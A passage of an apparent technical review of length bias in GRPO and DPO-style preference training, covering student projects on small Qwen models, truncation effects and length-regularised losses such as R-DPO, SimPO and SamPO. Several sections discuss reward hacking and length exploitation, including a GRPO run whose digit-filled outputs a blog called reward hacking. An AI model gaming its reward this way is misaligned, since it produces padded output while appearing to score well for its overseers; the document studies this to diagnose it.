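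Adding a length bonus to the reward in GRPO can make training discourage good responses that don't receive it. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48, and the last gets a bonus of 0.2 for being short. The group average rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The response with a reward of 0.52, originally the best, is now below average, so training makes it less likely. When Weng and colleagues applied Li and colleagues' length adjustment to stored groups of responses, it reversed the sign of 11.7 percent of the advantages. When rewards were reduced to pass or fail, it reversed 0.3 percent.

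A length penalty can have other side effects in a three-billion-parameter model. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports GRPO runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts, the same Skywork-Llama-8B reward model and four seeds per setting. Subtracting 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens shortened the responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Without the penalty, training did not change confidence or accuracy. The reward model may have contributed. When Fein and colleagues put an expression of doubt before a wrong maths answer, the reward model scored the answer lower 99 percent of the time. Such phrases also make a response longer, so a length penalty reduces its reward further.

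### A reward for short answers that filled the token limit

Long outputs can also appear when the reward explicitly favours short ones. The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to make Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was

$$r(y) = -\,\big|\,20 - \text{number of characters in } y\,\big|$$

A 20-character summary scores 0 and a 100-character one scores −80. The model wrote eight completions of up to 256 tokens for each post. Within the first 1% of an epoch, it began filling all 256 tokens with random numbers.

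Qwen's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so 256 tokens of digits are 256 characters long, and every completion scored −236. Every reward therefore equalled the group's mean, and every advantage was zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software usually adds a small constant to it before dividing.) The model received no training signal from these eight terrible summaries, just as it would have received none from eight perfect ones.

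Only the KL penalty could still change the model, and its coefficient was 0.001. The logged divergence soon fell to about 0.05, but the completions stayed at full length. If the 0.05 is an average per token, it adds up to about 13 over a whole completion, which is still a large divergence from the reference model. The average can be low because, after a long run of digits, the reference model also expects more digits.

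This was an optimisation failure, although the post calls it reward hacking. The model's outputs earned far less reward than an ordinary sentence would have. No rater, dataset or reward model had favoured length, and the reward function favoured shorter outputs above 20 characters. Training moved the model to a point where its samples no longer differed in reward, so it could not learn to produce shorter outputs again. The post doesn't establish what caused the first move towards long outputs.

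This looks different from length exploitation in the training logs. When a model exploits length, reward and length rise together. In this run, the reward was low and flat, its standard deviation within each group was zero, and every completion hit the token cap. If just one of the eight completions had stopped at 100 characters, its advantage would have been about 2.6 and the others' about −0.4, which would have restored the training signal. The post suggests a stronger KL penalty, a lower token cap, a better prompt or a larger model, all of which make it more likely that some completions end early enough to be reinforced.

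## What have class projects with about half a billion parameters or fewer found?

The most long-winded model in these projects had no preference training. A student in Stanford's 2025 CS224R course had only fine-tuned it on example responses. Given a prompt about buying a house in Lisbon or London, the model offered to help and then repeatedly wrote "Confidence: 95%".

Seven final reports from 2025 and one from 2026 describe training Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model the course assigns. None lists an average response length among its main results, so they can't establish whether DPO or reinforcement learning lengthened the answers. They are more useful as a record of other things that make output long. Each covers work by one student or a small team, usually with a single run per method. Other projects from the course may have measured length.

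### Verbosity before preference training

The student with the repetitive model trained it on the preferred responses in UltraFeedback for up to ten epochs. A second version added a penalty for long answers. The student then used DPO and reinforcement learning. Nemotron 70B Reward, the course's usual judge, compared each model's answers with a baseline's. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better.

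| Model | Win rate | Perplexity | Generation cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0% | 19.8 | not stated |
| SFT | 43.8% | 21.3 | 350 |
| SFT with length penalty | 54.9% | 20.7 | 350 |
| DPO | 59.3% | 18.9 | 256 |
| GRPO | 61.1% | 18.4 | 256 |

The student doesn't report confidence intervals or the number of test prompts, and notes that each result comes from one run, so the 1.8-point gap between DPO and GRPO could easily be chance. Nemotron also supplied the rewards for GRPO training, which gave the GRPO model an advantage when Nemotron judged it.

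It isn't clear which opponent the 50 percent was measured against. The student names Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, but an untuned base model is unlikely to tie exactly with it. The figure makes more sense if the opponent was the base model, since any model scores 50 percent against itself. In that case, the DPO and GRPO results are weak evidence of whether those models met the course's 60 percent target, which refers to the Instruct model.

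The student describes the repetition as verbosity bias and an attempt to game the reward, but overfitting is a more likely cause because SFT has no reward to game. SFT also raised perplexity from 19.8 to 21.3, even though the held-out text came from the same dataset as the training examples.

The decoding method may have made the problem worse. The student evaluated the models with beam search, which looks for a highly probable response instead of sampling one. Small models decoded this way often repeat a phrase over and over, because each copy tends to make another more probable. Even with ordinary sampling, if each copy had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another, the model would produce about 100 copies on average.

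The phrase probably came from UltraFeedback, where some responses end by stating a confidence level. A model that has learned this ending may repeat it if the model gives too little probability to the end-of-sequence token afterward.

### Did the length penalty do anything?

The penalty that the student added to the SFT loss was

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\max\big(0,\;|y'|-|y|\big)^2\Big]$$

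where $y'$ is a response from the model, $y$ is the example response and $\lambda$ is 0.001. A response 200 tokens longer than the example adds 40 to the loss, which is far more than a typical SFT loss of one or two per token.

However, adding this number to the loss need not change the model. A token count is a whole number that the program obtains after sampling, and the software that computes gradients treats it as a constant. To train on it, the program would have to estimate the gradient in the way that reinforcement learning does:

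$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\max\big(0,\;|y'|-|y|\big)^2\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\Big]$$

Descending this gradient makes overlong responses less probable, but the student doesn't mention doing so. The version with the penalty also had stricter early stopping, which could by itself reduce overfitting and explain the 11-point improvement in win rate.

The student found DPO's answers more concise, but that depends on which model they are compared with. For the house prompt, the SFT model with the length penalty wrote 15 words, the DPO model 39 and the GRPO model 46. The extra words were useful, since the 15-word answer says little more than that both are great cities, while the DPO model's answer compares their costs and job markets.

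The student doesn't say which of the two SFT models DPO started from, so DPO may have shortened the answers or more than doubled them. The token caps also make the lengths harder to compare, because lowering the cap from 350 to 256 would make the answers of a model that never stopped on its own look 27 percent shorter.

### Answers that continue into the next turn

A model can also run on without repeating itself. *CS224R Project Final Report* (Belanger, Dimopoulos and Hagos, 2025) includes several answers to a question about augmented reality in museums. The SFT model answers the question, writes a new one of its own about processing large amounts of data, starts to answer it, and breaks off mid-sentence. After DPO, the model does the same with a different invented question.

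Belanger and colleagues attribute their SFT model's question-and-answer style to overfitting on SmolTalk. The extra questions may have a simpler explanation. Many chat datasets contain conversations with several turns, and a model that has learned this format will write the user's next message unless generation stops at the end of its own turn. Either the model did not produce an end-of-turn marker, or the software did not stop at the marker. Stray punctuation between the turns would fit software that removed the markers from the text but kept generating. In that case, the model had learned to end its turn, and a software setting caused the extra text.

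DPO raised this team's win rate against the base model from 48.5 to 60.5 percent on 200 prompts. In the museum example, the answers before and after DPO both run until they are cut off, so greater length does not obviously explain the judge's preference for the DPO model.

Formatting can matter more than preference training. Another team fine-tuned the base model twice on SmolTalk before comparing five preference methods. The second time, they joined each prompt to its response and added a marker at the end of every turn. The fine-tuned model's win rate against the base model rose from 54.1 to 83.5 percent. The better of the two DPO models they tested won 57.4 percent of comparisons with the second fine-tuned model.

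The team changed more than the marker, and some of its win rates are hard to reconcile. One DPO model beat the SFT model in 52.3 percent of comparisons but beat the base model in only 58.6 percent, even though the SFT model had beaten the base model far more often.

Four teams used SmolTalk for SFT and had Nemotron compare the fine-tuned model with the base model. Their win rates ranged from 48.5 to 94.5 percent. The highest came from a model trained on 8,000 examples, and the lowest from one trained for three epochs on more than 400,000. Because the SFT models that DPO starts from differ so much, comparing DPO models from different projects reveals very little about DPO.

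### Repetition after DPO

The team with the 94.5 percent SFT model then applied DPO with β = 0.1. The DPO model won 62 percent of comparisons with the SFT model, but its answers were often long and repetitive. When asked how to improve a chocolate cake, the DPO model wrote "pineapple" dozens of times. The students didn't include any SFT answers for comparison, so the repetition may have begun before DPO.

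This team also sampled four answers from the DPO model and had Nemotron pick one of the best. They judged the selected answers to be more concise, but the two answers they print to the museum question are both about 360 words long. The selected one is a numbered list and repeats itself less, which probably makes it seem shorter. Judging length by reading a few samples is evidently unreliable.

In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) trained one model on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs and three others on pairs whose chosen responses had an authoritative, persuasive or sycophantic style. They noticed repetition even in the base model, and found that β = 0.1 reduced repetitive phrases in the ordinary run. For the stylised runs, they lowered β to 0.0075, which multiplies the learned reward by 133, and stopped after 100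 steps because the output was degenerating.

The authoritative model seemed wordier and more repetitive than the ordinary DPO model. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira did not measure the difference, and the two runs used different values of β, so the authoritative style may not be the cause. They also capped answers at 512 tokens but told the judge, a language model, that the limit was 750. The judge could have treated a cut-off answer as one that the model had ended badly.

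A fourth team found that the output of their DPO models became more repetitive and less coherent as they increased the training data towards 61,000 pairs. In their main runs, the DPO loss stayed close to 0.69. This is −log(0.5), the loss of a model that has learned no preference, so those runs are a poor test of whether DPO learns to favour length.

The same team then had GPT-4.1 mini write 2,500 new pairs, with up to 800 tokens for each preferred response and up to 400 for each rejected one. For the first time, the loss fell steadily. If the preferred responses were usually longer, the model could have lowered the loss by learning length alone. The model scored 0.025 on the class leaderboard, about the same as the 0.0275 from DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs. A token count of the answers would have made this a good test of length exploitation.

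| Project | Preference training | Generation cap | Students' explanation of long or poor output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with a length penalty | DPO, GRPO | 350 for SFT, 256 for the others | The SFT model pursued false signals of quality |
| Belanger and colleagues | DPO, reward-weighted training | not stated | The SFT model overfitted to question-and-answer text |
| Comparison of five methods | DPO, ORPO, RLOO and two others | 512 or 1,024 | Answers longer than the training examples became incoherent |
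| Choosing among four answers | DPO | 1,024 | Selecting a high-scoring answer reduced repetition |
| Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira | DPO on four styles | 512 | The authoritative style worsened existing repetition |
| Synthetic preference pairs | DPO and two variants | not stated | The data and the small model limited quality |
| DPO with and without SFT | DPO | not stated | A 256-token training limit may have hurt the model |
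| Arithmetic puzzles (2026) | RLOO | not stated | A more detailed reward made answers more alike |

### Truncated examples and generation caps

The team that compared five methods submitted the same models to the class leaderboard twice, once with answers of up to 512 tokens and once with up to 1,024. This unintentionally tested how the models stop generating. One of the models was trained with odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss on chosen responses and needs no reference model.

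| Method | Token limit in preference training | Score with a cap of 512 | Score with a cap of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 256 | not tested | 0.063 |
| DPO | 512 | 0.158 | 0.065 |
| DPO | 1,024 | not tested | 0.080 |
| ORPO | 512 | 0.190 | 0.068 |
| ORPO | 1,024 | not tested | 0.183 |

When the cap was raised from 512 tokens, the scores of both models fell by more than half. Answers that ended within 512 tokens would not have been affected, so many answers must have continued past that point and become worse. The models had looked much better with the lower cap because it cut off answers they failed to end.

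The team blamed their 256-token DPO model's poor leaderboard score on its short training examples. But they had submitted the model only with the higher cap, and at that cap it did about as well as the DPO model trained on examples of up to 512 tokens. The apparent effect of shorter training examples came from the evaluation setting.

Truncation during training can cause this failure to stop. When a program cuts every example at 512 tokens, longer examples lose their end-of-sequence token. The model can still learn how to end short answers, but it has no examples of how long ones end.

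ORPO recovered when the team raised the training limit to 1,024 tokens, but DPO did not. ORPO's SFT term could explain the difference, because it directly trains the model to produce the endings that the longer limit restores, and DPO has no such term. The evidence is only suggestive, because the team also changed the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs.

In DPO, truncation can also make the model less likely to stop. If the chosen response exceeds the length limit and the rejected one fits, only the rejected response keeps its end-of-sequence token, and training makes that token less probable. The effect reverses when only the rejected response is too long. Overall, truncation makes stopping less probable if chosen responses exceed the limit more often than rejected ones do.

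A tighter limit can instead hide a length preference in the data. The student who compared DPO with and without SFT had a GPU with little memory and cut each prompt and response to a combined 256 tokens. With a 56-token prompt, a chosen response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 300 would both shrink to 200, leaving no length difference for DPO to learn.

Even a token limit that seems generous can truncate many responses. *Aligning Qwen2.5-0.5B LLM with RLHF* describes a personal project outside the course that used HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, for SFT. It reports that a limit of 1,024 tokens for prompt and response together truncated about 38 percent of the training responses. Raising the limit to 4,096 reduced this to less than 1 percent.

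The token cap during evaluation then determines how much of the problem is visible. Suppose training has no effect on typical answers, which average 150 tokens, but raises the share of answers that never stop from 2 to 10 percent. The average length rises by 42 percent with a cap of 1,024 tokens, from 167 to 237 tokens, but by only 6 percent with a cap of 256, from 152 to 161.

Now suppose every answer ends properly, lengths are roughly exponential, and training doubles the true average from 150 to 300 tokens. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, nearly all of this growth is measured. With a cap of 256, the measured averages are 123 and 172, an increase of 40 percent. A reported increase of about 40 percent could therefore mean that typical answers doubled in length or did not change at all.

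### Tasks with little room for longer answers

Some class-sized experiments use tasks that can reveal little about length. In March 2026, Feng and Yang reported that DPO gave models of GPT-2's size small gains over SFT, and that the gains varied across tasks, which included paraphrase detection and sonnet writing.

A paraphrase label is a fixed short answer, so the chosen and rejected responses have practically the same length and preference training doesn't reward longer answers. Sonnets also vary little in length, since each has 14 lines of similar length. If the standard deviation of their length is 5 tokens, even the fairly steep length slope estimated for TL;DR would lengthen them by only about 4 tokens at β = 0.1, compared with about 26 for TL;DR summaries. A model could still add extra lines, but finding no growth in its sonnets would not suggest that GPT-2 avoids length bias in open-ended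 chat.

The 2026 CS224R project has a similar limitation, because extra text earns nothing in its task unless it helps the model find a solution. The project trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with RLOO on the Countdown puzzle. Adding partial credit for answers close to the target number raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt from 41 to 50 percent.

The scoring rule can even favour shorter responses. A wrong answer in the correct format earns at least 0.1 points, but a response without the required answer tags earns zero, so a model that is still reasoning when it reaches the generation cap gets nothing. Training therefore encourages the model to finish in time. FriendliAI's *cs224r default project ipo*, a page for another Countdown model based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, lists a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. That model's average score was 0.408, up from 0.366 after SFT. Some of this gain could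 come from finishing more often, and counting the responses that reached the limit would show whether it did.

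## What do length-regularised and length-normalised objectives change?

A length penalty can go into the preference loss. One of the CS224R students penalised long samples in the SFT loss, but a token count has no gradient to train the model with. R-DPO, Park and colleagues' length-regularised form of DPO, instead counts the tokens in the fixed responses of each preference pair. These counts have no gradient either, but they change how much weight each pair gets in training.

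LN-DPO, SimPO and SamPO average or sample the tokens of each response instead of using a length penalty, so a longer response doesn't get a larger score just because it has more terms to add up.

### A length penalty inside DPO

Park and colleagues start from the usual objective and subtract α from the reward for every token:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

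The solution has the same form as before, with r − α|y| in place of r:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss for one pair is

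$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h_w - \beta h_l + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

The length penalty has a plus sign because the expression inside σ, called the logit, has to match the raters' preferences as a whole. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) splits the logit into a preference margin and a length margin. When the chosen response is longer, the length margin already accounts for part of the preference, so the model's own log-ratios have to account for less of it.

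The sign of the length terms is easy to get wrong. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, starts from the correct objective but prints the loss with a minus sign before the length terms, which would reward longer answers. A student can check the code before the first update, when all log-ratios are zero. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer should have a loss of 0.47, whereas the wrong sign gives 0.97.

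Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and every token's log-ratio is +0.02. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.1, so DPO's margin is 0.1 even though the per-token change is the same for both responses. Apart from a factor of β, DPO weights the pair's gradient by σ(−0.1), which is 0.475. R-DPO's length penalty, with α = 0.01, adds 0.5 to the logit and cuts the weight to 0.354. If the raters had preferred the 50-token response, R-DPO's weight would be 0.646. Park and colleagues compare this to giving each pair its own learning rate.

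The length slope gives a rough guide to choosing α. If the reward depends only on length and rises by s per token, R-DPO leaves the model with a slope of s − α. Setting α equal to s should therefore cancel the length preference in the data, and a larger α should make the model favour short answers. The estimated slope for HH is 0.00072, so by this reasoning an α of 0.01 is about 14 times the value needed to cancel it.

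### Averaging or sampling the tokens

LN-DPO keeps the reference model but divides each log-ratio by the response's length. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}h_w - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}h_l\right)$$

*SimPO* also averages over tokens, but drops the reference model and uses the trained model's log-probabilities directly:

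$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The loss pushes the chosen response's score to exceed the rejected one's by at least a constant target margin, γ. In a test on eight H100 GPUs, leaving out the reference model cut running time by about 20 percent and memory use by about 10 percent compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. But no term in the loss keeps the model near its starting point.

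Ahrabian and colleagues point out that LN-DPO resembles SimPO with a different target margin for each pair. The margin is larger when the reference model gives the chosen response a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. They suggest that this may make LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels, since the margin is smaller for pairs in which the reference model gives both responses similar average log-probabilities.

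SamPO, from Lu and colleagues, keeps the reference model and the sum, but uses the same number of tokens from each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SamPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t\in S_w}h_{w,t} - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l}h_{l,t}\right)$$

Here $h_{w,t}$ and $h_{l,t}$ are the log-ratios of individual tokens. If the shorter response has $m$ tokens, $S_w$ and $S_l$ each contain $m$ randomly chosen positions, so all of the shorter response is used but only a random part of the longer one. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling to averaging because it preserves some of the variation among tokens.

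In the example with 100 and 50 tokens, the losses that keep a reference model give these results:

| Loss | Logit, longer response chosen | Gradient weight | Logit, shorter response chosen | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.475 | −0.1 | 0.525 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.354 | −0.6 | 0.646 |
| LN-DPO | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SamPO | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Values of β aren't comparable across these losses. LN-DPO and SimPO usually need a β between 1 and 3.5, because a difference between two averages is much smaller than a difference between two sums. With β = 2, each token in a 100-token response has a coefficient of 0.02.

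*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes LN-DPO as removing the artificial advantage of long responses. LN-DPO does remove the advantage that comes from adding up more terms, but a model can still learn to write longer responses. The example assumes that every token changes equally, whereas a model can lengthen its responses by making the end-of-sequence token less probable.

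In the earlier HH prediction for β = 0.1, the end-of-sequence token's log-ratio is −0.81 and every other token's is about +0.007. The average log-ratio is then −0.001 for a 100-token response and −0.009 for a 50-token one, because the longer response spreads the negative end-of-sequence log-ratio over more tokens. The longer response therefore still scores higher, so LN-DPO can teach the model to write longer responses if chosen responses are usually longer. The same is true of SamPO on average, since it includes the end-of-sequence token of the 100-token response only half the time.

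### R-DPO and SamPO on Pythia 2.8B

Park and colleagues' length penalty removed most of the increase in answer length that DPO caused in Pythia 2.8B. With α set to 0.01 for HH and 0.05 for TL;DR, the answers were only slightly longer on average than the SFT model's.

The shorter answers did about as well as those from DPO without the length penalty. GPT-4 compared both with the preferred answers in the datasets. At the same β, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, this is good evidence that much of the text DPO had added was of little use.

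R-DPO looks even better when compared with a model whose answers are of similar length. Park and colleagues compared R-DPO at a low β with ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, which also keeps answers fairly short. R-DPO's win rate was almost 20 points higher on HH and almost 15 points higher on TL;DR. However, a model trained with β = 0.5 stays closer to the SFT model, so it learns less overall, including about what makes an answer good. The comparison therefore shows that a length penalty is a better way to get short answers than a high β, but not that the penalty by itself improved quality.

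In the two-epoch run on HH, ordinary DPO's win rate peaked early, but R-DPO's kept rising. The final R-DPO model had a higher win rate than the final DPO model. Its answers were almost half as long, and it diverged less than 40 percent as much from the reference model.

Park and colleagues give different values of α in different places, so anyone repeating their experiments will have trouble choosing one. For TL;DR, they report 0.05 for the length comparison but 0.2 and 0.5 for the win rates. For HH, they report 0.005 and 0.01 in the main comparisons and 0.1 in the two-epoch run. The difference matters. If the two lengths in a TL;DR pair are independent, they typically differ by about 19 tokens, so an α of 0.5 would shift the logit by almost 10. Pairs with a longer chosen summary would then have almost no effect on training, at least early on.

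The results also don't fit the length-slope calculation, which had predicted the doubling under ordinary DPO quite well. With the HH slope, β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the exponential formula predicts that the average answer will shrink from 78 tokens to about 10, but it grew slightly. Training may have stopped far short of the optimum, or the model may have learned other preferences that the length-only formula ignores.

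Extrapolation could also be responsible. With a strong penalty, the implicit reward fell with length on responses from the dataset, as intended, but it still rose with length on answers the model wrote itself. That rise is hard to interpret because log-ratios tend to accumulate on a model's own text. Still, the failed prediction makes the good agreement for ordinary DPO weaker evidence that a length slope in the data caused the doubling.

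Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia 2.8B and added other methods. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 256 prompts with the SFT model's. One method combines DPO with an SFT term on the chosen responses, and another is a version of SamPO that updates the reference model during training.

| Method | HH win rate | HH tokens | TL;DR win rate | TL;DR tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 | 61.0% | 54 |
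| R-DPO | 69.0% | 246 | 58.1% | 47 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 | 33.3% | 32 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 | 65.7% | 70 |
| SamPO, updated reference | 79.1% | 138 | 73.6% | 50 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 86.1% | 41 | 45.7% | 41 |

R-DPO barely shortened the HH answers here, which conflicts with Park and colleagues' result. A smaller α could explain this, but so could a copying error, because R-DPO's average of 246.28 tokens is identical to that of another method, TDPO. R-DPO had a larger effect on a 13-billion-parameter model in the same paper, cutting the average from 372 tokens to 250, slightly below the SFT model's 262.

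SamPO, a loss designed to remove the dependence on length, more than halved the length of HH answers and raised the win rate by eight points. On TL;DR, however, its summaries were 29 percent longer than DPO's.

SimPO had the opposite problem on HH, where its answers averaged only 15 tokens. In one case where the dataset's preferred response was "I'll give you the links.", the SimPO model wrote "Sure!" Even so, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the SFT model's 79 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues suspect this was partly because the judge had to choose one of the two answers. A student who looked only at the win rate would not notice how short the answers had become.

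DPO with an SFT term had the highest HH win rate, with answers averaging 41 tokens, even though its loss doesn't treat length specially. On TL;DR, the same method did worse than the SFT model, so it isn't a general solution.

### Does length normalisation make answers shorter?

Ahrabian and colleagues compared LN-DPO with DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained on one set of safety and helpfulness data, tested on prompts from another, capped answers at 256 tokens, and scored them with a reward model. With the best settings for each method, DPO's answers averaged 120 tokens, LN-DPO's were 16 percent shorter, and SimPO's were 23 percent shorter.

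The best models were similar in quality. LN-DPO beat DPO on 49.5 percent of prompts and lost on 49.0 percent. SimPO did slightly better than both, but Ahrabian and colleagues were also more likely to find good settings for it, because they tried 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only five values of β for DPO.

Their results for less successful settings are more useful to a student who can do only a few runs. DPO's performance dropped sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run, while LN-DPO and SimPO dropped less. The advantage in length was less stable, and among the top quarter of settings, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO.

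*SimPO* tests length normalisation more directly by comparing the full method with a version that sums the log-probabilities. The comparison uses two Mistral models with seven billion parameters, one a base model after SFT and the other an instruction-tuned model.

| Model and benchmark | Length, averaged | Length, summed | Score, averaged | Score, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval | 1,868 | 2,345 | 21.5% | 11.9% |
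| Base, Arena-Hard | 699 | 851 | 16.6% | 9.4% |
| Instruction-tuned, AlpacaEval | 2,193 | 2,067 | 32.1% | 19.1% |
| Instruction-tuned, Arena-Hard | 539 | 679 | 21.0% | 16.3% |

The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, and the Arena-Hard scores are ordinary win rates. Averaging raised the score in all four comparisons. It shortened the answers by about 20 percent in three of them and lengthened them by 6 percent in the fourth. Without averaging, the models tended to write long, repetitive text.

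This is strong evidence that SimPO needs length normalisation, but much weaker evidence about DPO, because DPO's reference model already offsets the low log-probabilities of long responses.

SimPO does not reliably produce shorter answers than DPO. On AlpacaEval, its answers were 26, 21 and 13 percent longer than DPO's in three settings and 3 percent shorter in the fourth. Its length-controlled win rate was higher than DPO's in all four settings. R-DPO's answers were 1 to 10 percent shorter than DPO's.

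*SimPO* also reports results for a version of DPO that averages over tokens, which has the same loss as LN-DPO. Averaging raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1 to 21.0 percent for the Mistral base model but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 percent for the instruction-tuned one. The paper attributes this to the data, because the base model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs, which *SimPO* describes as strongly biased towards length, while the instruction-tuned model trained on pairs of its own responses, which had similar lengths. However, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* calls UltraFeedback's length distribution almost unbiased, so it would help to measure the bias in the exact version of the pairs a project uses.

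Djuhera and colleagues used length-normalised DPO on every dataset in their comparison of models with one to two billion parameters, so their results can't show whether this normalisation shortens answers.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* applies length-normalised DPO to Qwen3.5-4B, partly because the model could otherwise have learned to separate the chosen and rejected responses in 447 writing-style pairs by length alone. Length normalisation makes that harder but not impossible, since the model can still change how likely it is to end a response. Other pairs in the same dataset teach the model which software tool to call. In these pairs, the rejected response has the same length as the chosen one and differs only in naming the wrong tool, so a preference for longer or shorter responses can't help under any loss.

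### The cost for mathematics and code

A length penalty can hurt performance on tasks where good answers need to be long. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models (the largest has about 300 billion parameters), describes an early trial of length-regularised DPO. The penalty shortened outputs, but ordinary DPO performed better overall, particularly on mathematics and code. The report suggests that the penalty weakened training on the long solutions that difficult problems require.

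The worked example shows how this could happen. If a correct solution has 400 tokens and a wrong one has 100, an α of 0.01 adds 3 to the logit. At the start of training, the pair's weight is then 0.047 instead of 0.5, so the model learns very little from a pair that clearly distinguishes correct from incorrect mathematics.

The Ling report gives no scores for this comparison, but *SimPO* does for smaller models. On the GSM8K maths problems, R-DPO scored 3 to 6 points lower than ordinary DPO in three of four settings and 0.6 points higher in the other. Lu and colleagues found a drop of about 3 points for a 13-billion-parameter model and a gain of half a point for Llama-3-8B. DPO itself can also reduce maths scores. The instruction-tuned Llama-3 model in *SimPO* scored 68.7 on GSM8K before training with either method, 49.8 after DPO and 43.9 after R-DPO.

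Shorter solutions need not be worse if most of the lost text comes from incorrect ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes using SimPO to shorten a model's reasoning. On GSM8K, the length of incorrect answers fell much more than that of correct ones. On MATH, a harder set of problems, both fell by similar proportions.

The Ling report recommends research into penalties that adapt to the difficulty of a task. Tsymboi and colleagues used such a penalty in reinforcement learning, comparing the length of each response with that of a much larger Qwen model's answer to the same prompt. If the larger model uses 800 tokens for a proof and 20 for a date, the trained model is allowed a correspondingly longer response for the proof. R-DPO's fixed α applies the same penalty per token in both cases.

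### Why a successful remedy doesn't identify the cause

The papers on these methods explain DPO's verbosity in different ways. Park and colleagues emphasise extrapolation to text unlike the training data, while Lu and colleagues blame the sum over tokens. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* argues that DPO is too sensitive to pairs with large length differences. Each proposed remedy shortened answers in at least some experiments, but that alone doesn't show that the explanation behind it is right.

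An explicit penalty is especially uninformative about why responses are long, because it reduces length whatever the cause. Suppose a model sometimes fails to produce its end-of-sequence token. At the optimum with α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the penalty alone would make a 1,000-token response practically impossible, even though no one had preferred it for its length.

The penalty can also remove text that readers want. In the earlier case of the useful 40-token worked example, DPO with β = 0.1 raised the share of responses that include one from half to 98 percent. With α = 0.01, R-DPO subtracts 0.4 from the reward for including one, which nearly cancels its value to raters of 0.405. The share falls back to 51 percent and the average length returns to where it started. Someone who looked only at token counts would conclude that the penalty had fixed length bias, but the model has lost a real improvement.

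Removing the extra length may also fail to prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR with and without Park and colleagues' length penalty. In both cases, the win rate eventually fell as the model diverged further from its reference. The penalty improved results after an adjustment for length, but it may have made over-optimisation worse. DPO therefore exploited other features as well as length.

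To find the cause, a student would have to change one suspected source of length at a time. A small experiment could train the same SFT model with DPO and LN-DPO, once on the original pairs and once on pairs balanced for length. If DPO lengthened answers on the balanced pairs and LN-DPO didn't, the sum over tokens would be a plausible cause. If both methods lengthened answers only on the original pairs, the data would be the better explanation. The two Mistral settings in *SimPO* come close to this design, but they also differ in the starting model and in who wrote the responses. The paper also reports scores for LN-DPO without lengths.

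## How can a length effect be separated from a gain in quality?

Suppose a DPO model wins 60 percent of comparisons with the SFT model it started from, and its answers are 50 percent longer. The answers may be better for reasons unrelated to length, the extra text may improve them, or the judge may simply prefer long answers. An ordinary win rate can't distinguish these cases. Researchers either adjust the win rate statistically for length or compare answers of similar length. Both methods can remove credit for useful detail, so finding out whether the extra text is worth reading requires a further test.

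### Adjusting a win rate for length

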